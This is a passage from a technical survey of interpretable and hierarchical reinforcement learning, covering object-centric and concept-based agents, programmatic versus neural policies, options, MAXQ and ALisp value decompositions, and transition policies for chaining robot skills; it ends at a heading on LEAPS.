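Agents that read objects still learn other shortcuts. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, the player crosses a road where all the cars have stopped. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of 15 altered games, but every type of agent did worse overall. SCoBots' performance fell the least, by about 20%. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that read objects, but most changes to how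 a game plays still greatly reduced their performance.

### Which symbols a policy needs

Removing a symbol helped in Pong, but removing the wrong one can make a task impossible. The key-and-door task, for example, needs a symbol for whether the agent has the key. In Ms. Pac-Man, a list of moving objects is not enough because it leaves out the maze walls.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves around a ring of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, and earns a point for every step it spends on square 1 or 3. If its only symbol is "the number is even", it can stay on odd squares and leave even ones, for an average return of 9.5. If its only symbol is "the number is divisible by three", it cannot tell square 1 from squares 2 and 4, so it leaves square 1 unnecessarily and averages 9.1.

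To measure this kind of loss, they look at every pair of states that have the same symbol values and find the largest difference in the value of any action between them. If that difference is $\epsilon$, the best policy using the symbols falls short of the best possible policy by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this comes to $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. In a task like DoorKey, where the total reward is at most 1, the guarantee would be informative only if $\epsilon$ were below 0.00005. The quantity $\epsilon$ is more useful for choosing symbols. Raman and colleagues built an algorithm that picks a limited number of concepts from a larger set to keep $\epsilon$ small, and it recovered sets that people had chosen by hand. A person or a language model still has to supply the larger set.

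### Learning symbols from pixels

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced OCAtari with a vision model that learns to find objects without labels. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. The researchers then trained a neural policy on the resulting relations and extracted if-then rules from it. The table shows the best of four configurations in each case.

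| Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, raw screen | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Network, true objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, the vision model causes most of the drop in score, and the rules cause a further drop. The Pong result looks better but was fragile. With learned objects, the rules from the other three configurations all scored below zero, so they lost. In Skiing, the vision model often labelled trees as the player.

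Labels can help, but reinforcement learning may involve millions of states, far too many for people to label. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed by alternating between two stages. The first runs the current policy, collects labels for the states where several concept models disagree most, and trains the concept layer on those labels. The second freezes that layer and trains the rest of the policy. Three simpler environments, including a version of DoorKey with 12 concepts, needed at most 500 labels each, while Pong and Boxing needed up to 5,000. With perfect labels, the method did not reduce performance. When a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) provided the labels, the method worked in some environments but not in others. The part of the policy that turns concepts into actions was still a neural network.

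By 2026, learned concepts were good enough for some real-robot tasks. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes yes-or-no concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and people review them. A vision-language model then labels recorded camera images, and a small layer on top of a fixed vision network learns to predict the labels. A decision tree at most seven levels deep uses the predictions to pick the robot's next skill. Wen and colleagues measured how far into an episode the tree got before its choice first differed from an expert's. The averages were 95% for putting away fruit and snacks, 85% for heating bread, 95% for preparing a cola and 37% for brewing coffee. A vision-language model that chose skills directly averaged 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks.

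These trees use the concepts from both the previous and current steps. Without the previous step's concepts, the score for heating bread fell from 85% to 36%. The robot uses some skills more than once in that task, and a single image doesn't always show which stage the robot has reached.

A simple relation such as "left of" can need a different meaning in each environment. In the game Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is only useful if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a generic function for each such relation. A small neural network then learns a version for the specific environment, taking the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returning a value from 0 to 1. Training rewards the network both for helping the agent score and for staying close to the generic function.

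In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, agents using hand-written relations scored 3,683, and those using the best learned relations scored 3,625. Agents scored 910 to 1,112 with the generic functions left unchanged and 1,280 with relations trained on reward alone, so the method needed both the generic functions and training on reward. In the full game, where a neural policy shares control, agents with learned relations earned the most points but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for those with hand-written relations. In Seaquest, by contrast, agents with hand-written relations earned the most points but never completed the goal of rescuing all six divers, while those with learned relations did so about once per episode. People or other tools still supplied the objects, the list of relations and the logical rules.

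### Shared errors and misleading names

Components that read the same symbol share its errors. If `front_is_clear()` returns true in front of a glass wall, every subroutine that uses it to walk will fail there, however carefully someone checked the subroutine. This weakens Filan's hope that errors in separately trained modules would be uncorrelated. But repairing the sensor also fixes all the subroutines at once.

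Small error rates compound, as they do in a chain of components. If a policy reads 12 independent symbols that are each right 99% of the time, the chance of reading them all correctly for 30 steps is under 3%. Many of the errors will be harmless because the current decision does not depend on the misread symbols. But Raman and colleagues prove that even very accurate concepts give no worst-case protection, because the few errors may fall on the states that the policy most needs to tell apart.

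An error in a named symbol is at least easy to trace. In one bread-heating episode, Wen and colleagues' robot had already put the bread in the microwave, but the tree selected opening the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When they set the value to 1 by hand, the tree selected the correct action. The manual change corrects only that decision, and the vision layer may produce the same error again.

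Leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name does not suggest, is harder to notice. For example, if "bread inside microwave" is 0.9 when the door is closed and 0.7 when it is open, a tree that splits at 0.8 would be using the door's position, even though the split is labeled as a test for bread. Training can encourage leakage. Wen and colleagues train their concept layer to predict the expert's next skill as well as the labels, so anything that helps predict the skill may end up in the concept values. They do not report a test for this. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a 2025 dissertation, raises the possibility that leakage could make a bottleneck in reinforcement learning obsolete.

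Shindo and colleagues' relations show how far a learned meaning can drift from the generic one. In their skiing game, "left of the flag" came to mean left of the flag and some way uphill of it, which is when the skier needs to steer. In Kangaroo, the agent reached its goal more often as the meanings drifted. Some of the drift was wrong, though. In some runs, "left of the ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was more active on the top platform wherever the ladder was, probably because reaching the top brings such a large reward. None of this can be seen from the rules alone, and Shindo and colleagues found it by mapping where each relation was active.

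Some learned symbols have no names. In *Prism* (2026), a clustering algorithm groups the internal features of a trained Go-playing network, and a second policy sees only the number of the current group. This bottleneck is very narrow, but people can't interpret a label like "group 12" until somebody works out what the positions in that group have in common.

Other researchers avoid depending on the symbols. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the output of a vision-language model as noisy and use it only to guide exploration during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) blanks out every pixel that does not belong to an object and gives the rest to an ordinary network. Both approaches tolerate imperfect symbols, but neither produces a policy that a person can read in terms of those symbols.

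### Whether programs generalize better

Researchers often argue that programs are also better than neural networks at out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, meaning that they keep working in situations unlike those in training. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments behind this claim. They suspected that the neural networks had often done badly because of their inputs or rewards.

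In TORCS, NDPS's programs had coped with new tracks better than networks did, but they also drove more slowly, which makes sharp turns easier. The reward at each step was

$$\beta V_x \cos\theta - |V_x \sin\theta| - V_x |d|$$

where $V_x$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress, and the other two penalise drifting and driving fast away from the centre. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 to make speed less valuable. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, with the share of networks that finished each new track in brackets.

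| Track | NDPS program | Network, $\beta=1$ | Network, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks generalized fairly well, but the percentages include only those that learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the "100%" figure is based on four networks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that NDPS would also fail on new tracks if it were better at maximising the original reward.

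Earlier experiments in Karel had compared LEAPS, a method that searches for Karel programs, with a network that received the whole grid as input and with a more complex network that had a memory and received only the squares around the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a simple network the same local sensors that the programs use, plus its last action. The last action helps because different situations can produce the same sensor readings. An agent on a staircase, for instance, may get the same readings going up as going down. Each entry gives the average return on the small training grid, then on a 100 × 100 grid.

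| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 |
| Network with memory, local sensors | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 0.63, 0.15 | 0.36, 0.37 | 0.32, 0.02 |
| Simple network, local sensors and last action | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

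The simple network solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grid, and beat the programs on two of them. It failed on Harvester, scoring 0.04, but the programs scored 0.00. Harvester's step limit may have contributed, because the network had about three steps per grid square in training and one in the large test.

These results suggest that much of the programs' advantage came from the inputs people chose for them. "Follow the right-hand wall" works in a maze of any size, and it is much easier to learn from a sensor for the square to the right than from a picture of the whole maze. The memory network also had local sensors and still failed, so a simple design that was easy to train mattered too. The program form can also help, because the search for a short program can itself select inputs, as when NDPS left most of the car's sensors unused. But a test that gives the program a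 few well-chosen symbols and the network all the inputs cannot separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of the program.

Results on the parking task were less clear. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines using Inala and colleagues' method, along with 15 neural networks, and tested them on tighter spaces. The state machines' average success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. However, two of the state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the networks did.

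Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that better tests would require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue, which store items and return the newest or the oldest first, respectively. An agent could use one to remember which squares it still has to explore. Their example is a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall no longer works reliably. They used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that uses a queue to find the shortest path. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes, while a network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

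The program reads the goal's position and a complete map of the walls, and plans the whole route before the agent moves. In the motivating problem, the agent senses only nearby squares. The network seems to have had only local sensors and its last action. A fairer test would give the program and the network the same map, or make both explore the maze without one.

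## How one component calls another and hands over control

Even with reliable symbols, two components that each work alone can fail when run in sequence. The first has to stop at the right moment, in a state from which the second can start. In the key-and-door program, `open_door()` comes after `fetch_key()`, but neither line specifies where the agent will stand, which way it will face, or what should happen if it never got the key.

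### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard description of a callable component, which it calls an option. An option has three parts: an initiation set, which lists the states where it may start; a policy; and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door, for example, could start wherever there is a door, have a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stop once the door is open. A single action like "turn left" also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

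The value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ has two parts:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s')\right]$$

The option runs for $k$ steps, collects the rewards $r_1$ to $r_k$, and stops in state $s'$. The last term contains the continuation value $V(s')$, which is the expected return after the option hands back control. Suppose `fetch_key` takes ten steps, earns its only reward, 0.5, on the last step, and leaves the agent in a state worth 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the option's value is $0.5 \times 0.99^{9} + 0.4 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.82. Nearly half of that value depends on what other components do afterwards.

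A high-level policy can choose among options just as an ordinary policy chooses among actions, which makes planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms, where each option takes the agent to one of the current room's two doorways. With the goal in a doorway, two rounds of planning with these options gave a complete and optimal policy, while two rounds with single steps gave correct values only within two squares of the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single steps as well, because the options lead only to doorways.

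If options run in a fixed sequence and one stops outside the next one's initiation set, Sutton and colleagues have the agent skip the next one. In the key-and-door task, an agent that gave up looking for the key would skip `open_door` and go straight to `put_key_down_in_next_room`. Skipping keeps a component from running where its designer did not intend it to, but it leaves the door closed.

Handing over control also works only if the initiation set is accurate. Sutton and colleagues define the initiation set as the states where an option is allowed to start. Later work on robots often uses the term for the states from which a component actually succeeds. These sets can differ, for example when a designer allows `open_door` to start whenever the agent has the key, but the learned policy works from only half of those states.

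So far, each option has kept control until it stops. Klissarov and colleagues call this arrangement "call-and-return". It is the most like a subroutine, but it can be wasteful. Sutton and colleagues therefore also let the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again is worth more. They prove that this never lowers the expected return if the values are correct. However, it makes the policy harder to follow, because a reader who sees the agent start `fetch_key` cannot assume that the option will finish, and must know the values to predict when the agent will switch.

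Other methods have no handoffs. *Composing Task-Agnostic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Johnson et al., 2019) gives a simulated four-legged robot separate policies for moving left, right, up and down. At each step, a neural network assigns a weight to every policy, and the robot's action is the weighted combination. The robot can therefore move diagonally without a new component, but the names of the four policies no longer describe what it is doing. To follow its behavior, a reader would need the weights at every step, and the network that produces them is opaque.

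### Programs with choices left open

A programmer often knows roughly how to do a task but not how to make every decision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1998) let the programmer write the known part and leave the rest to learning. These programs, called hierarchies of abstract machines, are made of state machines that can call each other. Each machine has four types of state. An action state acts in the environment, a call state runs another machine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state leaves the next step to be learned.

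Parr and Russell tested this on a maze with about 3,600 states. The top machine chooses one of four directions at each intersection. A second machine moves along the hallway in that direction. When it meets an obstacle, it chooses among four strategies: two back away from the obstacle and two follow the wall. Machines at the third level carry out the strategies. The learner only has to work out which option to take in the choice states. With the machines, it reached a given level of performance after 270,000 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed 9,000,000. Much of that improvement came from the knowledge that Parr and Russell had built into the machines.

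The partial program is readable, but the learned part is a table that stores an estimated value for every alternative in each combination of environment state and choice state. A person can see from the program that the agent will either back off or follow the wall, but has to look up the exact square in the table to find out which. Parr and Russell also treat a machine with two callers as two separate machines, so its choices may depend on the caller. Someone who has worked out what the machine does for one caller may have to work it out again for the other.

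In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2000) made such programs much shorter by adding features of ordinary programming languages, including parameters, memory and interrupts. They tested this on a robot that delivers mail, patrols a building, recharges its battery and cleans its camera. A direction parameter let one routine for crossing a room replace a separate routine for each direction. The program needed 9 machines, compared with 63 in the older language. The robot's world had 38,400 states, but the robot had to learn what to do at only 7,816 choice points.

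In a further step, Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a version of the programming language Lisp with open choices, later known as ALisp. Here is part of an ALisp program for a taxi, rewritten in the notation used for the key-and-door task:

```
def serve():
    p = choose(waiting_passengers())
    get_passenger(p)
    put_passenger(p)

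def get_passenger(p):
    go_to(location(p))
    pick_up()

def go_to(place):
    while position() != place:
        move(choose(north, south, east, west))
```

The `choose` statements mark the decisions the agent has to learn to make. The same `go_to` routine takes the taxi to a passenger and then to the destination, and a similar `go_to(place)` component would suit the key-and-door task.

### Dividing up the value of a decision

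If several callers share a component, it would be convenient to learn its value once and add whatever is specific to each caller. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, developed a method for this called MAXQ. A programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. The value of calling component $a$ from subtask $i$ in state $s$ is then

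$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

where $V(a,s)$ is the reward to expect while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward to expect after $a$ finishes but before subtask $i$ does. The component $a$ may itself be a subtask that calls others, and its value then breaks down in the same way.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. Every action costs 1, and delivering the passenger earns 20. Suppose the passenger is one square to the north and the destination is seven moves from there. The taxi has to move north, pick up the passenger, drive seven squares and put the passenger down, so the total is $20 - 10 = 10$. MAXQ computes this total as

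$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{move north}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{finish driving}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{finish getting}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{finish the task}} = 10$$

After the move north, the taxi has arrived, so the drive incurs no further penalty. Getting the passenger still requires a pickup, which carries a penalty of 1. Completing the whole task then takes eight more actions, with a total penalty of 8, and earns a reward of 20, for a net of 12.

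Each number depends on only part of the situation. For example, the penalty for driving to a location does not depend on who is in the taxi or where that person wants to go next, so the driving subtask can ignore both. The taxi can then learn to drive once and use the result for pickups and deliveries. Separating the penalty for a component from the penalty for what follows could also help a person understand why the agent preferred one call to another.

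However, MAXQ's equation stops at the end of the current subtask. While the taxi is driving to the passenger, the values it compares cover only the drive. ALisp adds a third term:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) splits the Q-function into $Q_r$, the reward during the chosen action or call; $Q_c$, the reward after that until the current subroutine ends; and $Q_e$, all reward after the subroutine ends. For a taxi on its way to a passenger, $Q_e$ includes the reward from delivering that passenger and serving all the later ones. It may therefore depend on almost every variable in the environment, which makes it hard to learn. Leaving out $Q_e$ makes learning easier, but the agent may then choose a poor way to end the subroutine.

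### A room with two doors

Dietterich illustrates the problem with leaving it out using a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room, which ends at either door, and another for reaching the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one.

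Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. The lower door is the quickest way out of the room, but the whole trip takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves that way and only $4 + 2 = 6$ through the upper door. The upper door is better whenever it is less than four moves farther away than the lower one.

A policy that always takes the nearest door is recursively optimal, meaning that each component is the best for its own subtask, given the components it calls. A policy that takes the door with the lower total is hierarchically optimal, meaning that it is the best policy the hierarchy can express. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may fall short of the best possible policy if the programmer's hierarchy cannot express it.

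Dietterich could correct the robot's choice by adding a penalty of 2 for leaving through the upper door and 6 for the lower. These are the continuation values of the two doors, so the exit component would then take the rest of the journey into account. But the penalties depend on the other room, and somebody would have to change them whenever the goal moved. Dietterich discusses an algorithm that starts from guesses and corrects them automatically, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly, which can take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

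The stopping conditions can also trap the robot in a loop. This can happen if the robot can move west as well and the second subtask ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot would go back through the door, enter again and repeat this forever, even though each component would be achieving exactly what the programmer specified.

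A neater solution is to make the exit a parameter. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ designer can get hierarchical optimality where it matters by passing the relevant features of the state to a subtask. Here the caller could choose between `leave_by(upper_door)` and `leave_by(lower_door)`. Each call has an obvious meaning, and the comparison between the doors is in the caller, where a reader would look for it. The drawbacks are that the agent has more subtasks to learn and the designer must know in advance which differences between exits will matter.

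### When a component's name stops being true

A recursively optimal component is easier to read and reuse because its behavior doesn't depend on its caller. Dietterich chose recursive optimality for this reason. A component tuned to its caller can earn more reward, but someone who reads it without the caller may misunderstand it.

Andre and Russell wrote their mail robot's program on the assumption that the robot would patrol four locations until there was mail to deliver. Their rewards penalized late deliveries, though, so waiting in the mail room was better than patrolling. The program had no instruction for waiting, so the robot learned to make choices inside the navigation routine, `Nav`, that kept it in the mail room instead of taking it to the place the caller had named. This policy was optimal, but anyone who read `Nav(destination)` as "go to the destination" would have misunderstood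 what the robot was doing.

When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent loitering, `Nav` went back to its intended meaning, but the robot's policy became suboptimal. So in this program, return and readability conflicted. But if the program had included a component called `wait_for_mail`, the robot could probably have earned the higher return without misusing `Nav`. Andre and Russell suggest a similar process, in which designers look at the learned behaviour and adjust the program. This depends on somebody noticing that a routine's meaning has changed, which would be harder with hundreds of routines than with nine.

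Marthi and colleagues identify a condition under which the conflict disappears. If a component always ends in the same state, whatever choices it makes along the way, those choices cannot affect what happens afterwards. The basic taxi's `go_to` meets this condition because it always leaves the taxi at the requested location and everything else unchanged. The best route is therefore the same for every caller. But if the taxi can run out of fuel, different routes leave different amounts in the tank, and the best route may depend on what the taxi has to do next.

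Choosing a passenger does not meet the condition even when the task leaves out fuel, because the choice determines where the taxi ends up. In a 6 × 6 world with two passengers, a recursively optimal learner took generous passengers to remote places slightly too often, because it ignored the disadvantage of being far from the next fare.

For cases like this, Marthi and colleagues have each caller pass its component a function that gives the value of every state in which the component might end. The function needs to include only variables that are relevant to the caller and that the component can affect. A taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when choosing a street, even if share prices affect the driver's future income. If the function is as simple as "upper door −2, lower door −6", it could serve as a readable description of the caller's preferences. If it is a neural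 network with dozens of inputs, a person could read all the component's code and still be unable to predict its choices.

### A fast fetch and a careful fetch

The same problem arises when components sometimes fail. Suppose there are two versions of `fetch_key`. The fast one takes the shortest route and gets the key 95% of the time, but often stops in a position from which the rest of the program has trouble getting through the door. The careful one tries to finish facing the door with a clear path ahead. It gets the key only 85% of the time, but leaves the agent in a much better position. With made-up numbers for the rest of the program:

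| Version | Gets the key | Rest succeeds from there | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Careful | 85% | 80% | 68% |

A developer who tested each of the two versions on its own would choose the fast one and lose almost half of the successes. Improving the fast version would not help much, because the whole task would succeed only 40% of the time even if that version always got the key.

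If a developer improved the rest of the program so that it succeeded 90% of the time from either position, the fast version would be the better choice. It would complete the task 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the careful version. Editing one component can therefore change which version of another works better.

Longer chains make these errors worse. Ten parts at 95% each give only about 60%, and to reach 90% overall, each part would have to succeed about 99% of the time. But multiplying success rates is valid only if they are the right ones:

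$$P(\text{all succeed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(i \text{ succeeds} \mid 1, \dots, i-1 \text{ succeeded})$$

Each factor is one component's success rate when it starts from the states that the earlier components leave after succeeding. Suppose the fast fetch succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest of the key-and-door program succeeds 95% of the time from random positions. Multiplying these rates gives 90%, but the true success rate is still 38% because the fast fetch does not leave the agent in random positions.

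A component's measured success rate may not apply after somebody replaces an earlier component, because the replacement may end in different states. A library of 20 components has 380 ordered pairs that might need testing, and testing pairs may not be enough, because the states in which one component ends may also depend on what ran before it. A formal contract would avoid some of this testing if it stated which start states a component can handle and which end states it guarantees.

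### Adding a transition between components

A developer can add a short behaviour that prepares the agent for the next component, instead of testing every pair of components. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, trained one such transition policy for each component. It runs just before that component, whichever one came earlier, so 20 components need 20 transition policies rather than one for each of the 380 ordered pairs.

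The obvious reward for a transition policy is whether the next component succeeds. This gives very little guidance, because the policy may take many steps before it receives a single yes or no. Lee and colleagues therefore train a second network, a proximity predictor, to estimate how close the agent is to a good starting state:

1. Run the transition policy, then the next component.
2. If the component succeeds, label each state along the transition $\delta^n$, where $\delta$ is a number below 1 and $n$ is the number of steps that were left before a good starting state. If it fails, label every state 0.
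3. Train the predictor on these labels.
4. Reward the transition policy at each step for any increase in the predicted proximity, and again at the end for the final value.

These steps repeat throughout training. If the transition policy reaches states that the predictor rates too highly, the next component fails when it starts from them, and the predictor learns to rate them lower.

Lee and colleagues tested this on walking robots and on a simulated robot arm with nine joints. The table gives the average number of successes per run on the arm's tasks.

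| Method | Repeated picking up | Repeated catching | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained from scratch (PPO) | 0.95 | 4.26 | 0.00 |
| Components without transitions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Transitions rewarded for success only | 0.99 | 4.87 | 0.05 |
| Transitions rewarded for proximity | 4.84 | 4.97 | 0.92 |

Without transitions, the arm usually picked up or caught one object and then failed, even though the next step required the same skill. Presumably the first success left the arm in a pose that had not occurred in the skill's training. The network trained from scratch had five times as much training and more detailed rewards, but did well only on catching. For picking up, almost all of the improvement came from the proximity predictor.

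Adding transitions and predictors doesn't make the robot's behaviour much more readable. In these experiments, hand-written rules chose the components, but the components, transitions and predictors were all neural networks. If the components had been readable programs, adding transitions would have put an opaque part before each one. A person could still say what each transition is for, such as "get ready to pick up". But a transition is rewarded only for getting the next component to succeed, so it may undo something else that an earlier component achieved.

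Transitions are also less reliable on harder tasks. *Learning Setup Policies* (2021) tested a simulated two-legged robot that had to switch from walking to a difficult jump. Switching directly succeeded 1.5% of the time, while Lee and colleagues' method succeeded 51.3% of the time. The paper's own method, which trains a "setup policy" to run before each switch and a separate model to determine when the robot is ready, did better than both. *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks* handles the missing reward differently, by training the transition policy to produce states and actions like those of the next policy.

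### Changing the components themselves

A transition policy may be unable to reach a good starting state for the next component. For example, a robot that has just attached one table leg may have knocked the next leg across the room, and moving its arm into a better position will not bring the leg back. One solution is to retrain the second component to start from more states. But it will then usually end in more varied states too, so the third component has to handle even more starting states, and so on along the chain.

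Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, address this growth by also making each component finish more tidily. Their method, T-STAR, first trains the components separately. For each component, it then trains a network called a discriminator to distinguish the states from which that component has succeeded from the states in which the previous one ends. The reward for component $i$ becomes

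$$R_i = \lambda_1 R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3 D_{i+1}(s_{\text{end}})$$

The first two terms reward the component for doing its own subtask and for imitating the behavior in recorded demonstrations. The last term applies only when the component finishes successfully, and is larger if the next component's discriminator rates the final state as a good starting point. The weights $\lambda$ balance the three terms.

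In simulated furniture assembly, a method that only retrains each component to accept the states left by the one before succeeded 59% of the time on a table and 0% on a chair. T-STAR, which also constrains the states each component ends in, raised these rates to 87% and 56%.

The last term in T-STAR's reward is a rough estimate of continuation value, so it moves each component away from recursive optimality and towards behaviour that helps the whole chain. This adds no extra behaviour between components, but it makes each component depend on its neighbours, so what it learned may not suit a different chain. A transition policy does add behaviour between components, but it leaves the original components unchanged for other tasks.

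*Sim-to-Real Learning for Humanoid Box Loco-Manipulation* (2023) trains five skills for a humanoid robot in order. The standing policy learns to start from states the walking policy produces, the policy for picking up a box learns to start from states the standing policy produces, and so on. This prepares each skill for the states in which the previous one usually ends, but it doesn't train the earlier skill to end in a state that suits the next. When switching skills, the robot also blends the actions of the old and new policies over ten time steps to avoid a sudden jerk.

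In simulated basketball, it is hard to specify exactly which poses belong between dribbling and shooting. *Learning to Ball* (2025) adds a "gathering" policy between the two and trains all three together, with 512 copies of the simulation for each policy. The gathering policy and the other two can then adapt to each other, but changing one may require retraining the others.

*SkillMimicGen* (2024) uses a handoff that a person could follow more easily. When a robot arm finishes one skill, a learned model predicts the position and orientation from which the hand should start the next. An ordinary motion planner, which needs no training, then plans a path and moves the hand there. The model's prediction is still opaque, but a person can inspect the predicted pose before the robot moves. This works because the starting condition is mostly where the hand is. The method would be harder to apply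 to a running robot, which also has to arrive with the right speed and balance.

Components that are short programs may not need a separate transition if they already work well together. A method called HIPO searches for such compatible programs.

### Training several levels at once

Training components together creates another difficulty. Dietterich proves that each subtask in a hierarchy is its own well-defined decision problem if the policies of all the components below it are fixed. The caller treats `fetch_key` as a single action with certain possible results, but those results keep changing while `fetch_key` is still learning.

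Suppose a high-level policy can either call `fetch_key` or look for another way into the next room. Early in training, `fetch_key` might succeed 10% of the time, so the high-level policy learns to avoid it. `fetch_key` then gets little practice and improves slowly. Even if it eventually succeeds 95% of the time, the high-level policy's estimates still include the early failures.

Changes in later components can also affect earlier ones. The careful version of `fetch_key` is better while the rest of the program succeeds from 80% of its final states and 40% of the fast version's. As the rest of the program improves, the fast version may become better. If `fetch_key` then switches to it, the later components start from different states, and some of what they learned may no longer apply. Each component could keep adapting to an earlier version of the others.

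This can happen even if each component is already optimal for its own subtask. Two equally short routes to the key may end on different squares, so the caller's problem depends on which route the component takes. Dietterich's proof that MAXQ converges deals with this by fixing the order in which the agent breaks ties. The proof then works upward from single actions, because the estimates at each level can converge only after those below have converged.

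A simpler solution is to train the lowest components first, freeze them, then train the level above. Each level then has a stable problem to learn, and anyone who has checked a component's code can rely on it staying the same. But a frozen component cannot adapt to what its caller turns out to need. As a compromise, T-STAR trains the components separately, then fine-tunes them in turn. This gives them a reasonable starting point, but any description written before the fine-tuning needs checking again.

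## Learning to compose programs from reward

In most of those chains, people decided what each component should do and then trained it as a neural network. Other researchers have tried to learn short programs, and the order in which to run them, using only the task's reward. Nearly all of this work uses the Karel grid world.

### The Karel tasks

Karel began as a language for teaching beginners to program. Its agent moves around a walled grid and handles objects called markers. It has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put marker, pick marker) and five sensors. Three sensors detect whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right are clear, and the other two detect the presence and absence of markers on the current square. A program combines the actions and sensors with `if`, `if-else`, `while` and `repeat`.

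Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) point out in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that the version of the language researchers use lacks the original's subroutines and variables, so researchers have to compose programs from outside it.

There are three sets of tasks, each scored out of 1:

- **Karel** (2021) has six tasks. The agent climbs stairs (StairClimber), puts a marker in each corner (FourCorner), adds markers to marked squares (TopOff), finds a marker in a maze (Maze), collects rubbish along the walls of an apartment (CleanHouse) or picks up a marker from every square (Harvester).
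- **Karel-Hard** (2023) has four. Besides DoorKey, the agent visits every square without crossing its own path (OneStroke), puts exactly one marker on every square (Seeder) or eats 20 markers without hitting its own growing body (Snake).
- **Karel-Long** (2024) has five repetitive tasks that take more than 3,000 actions.

### LEAPS: searching a learned space of programs

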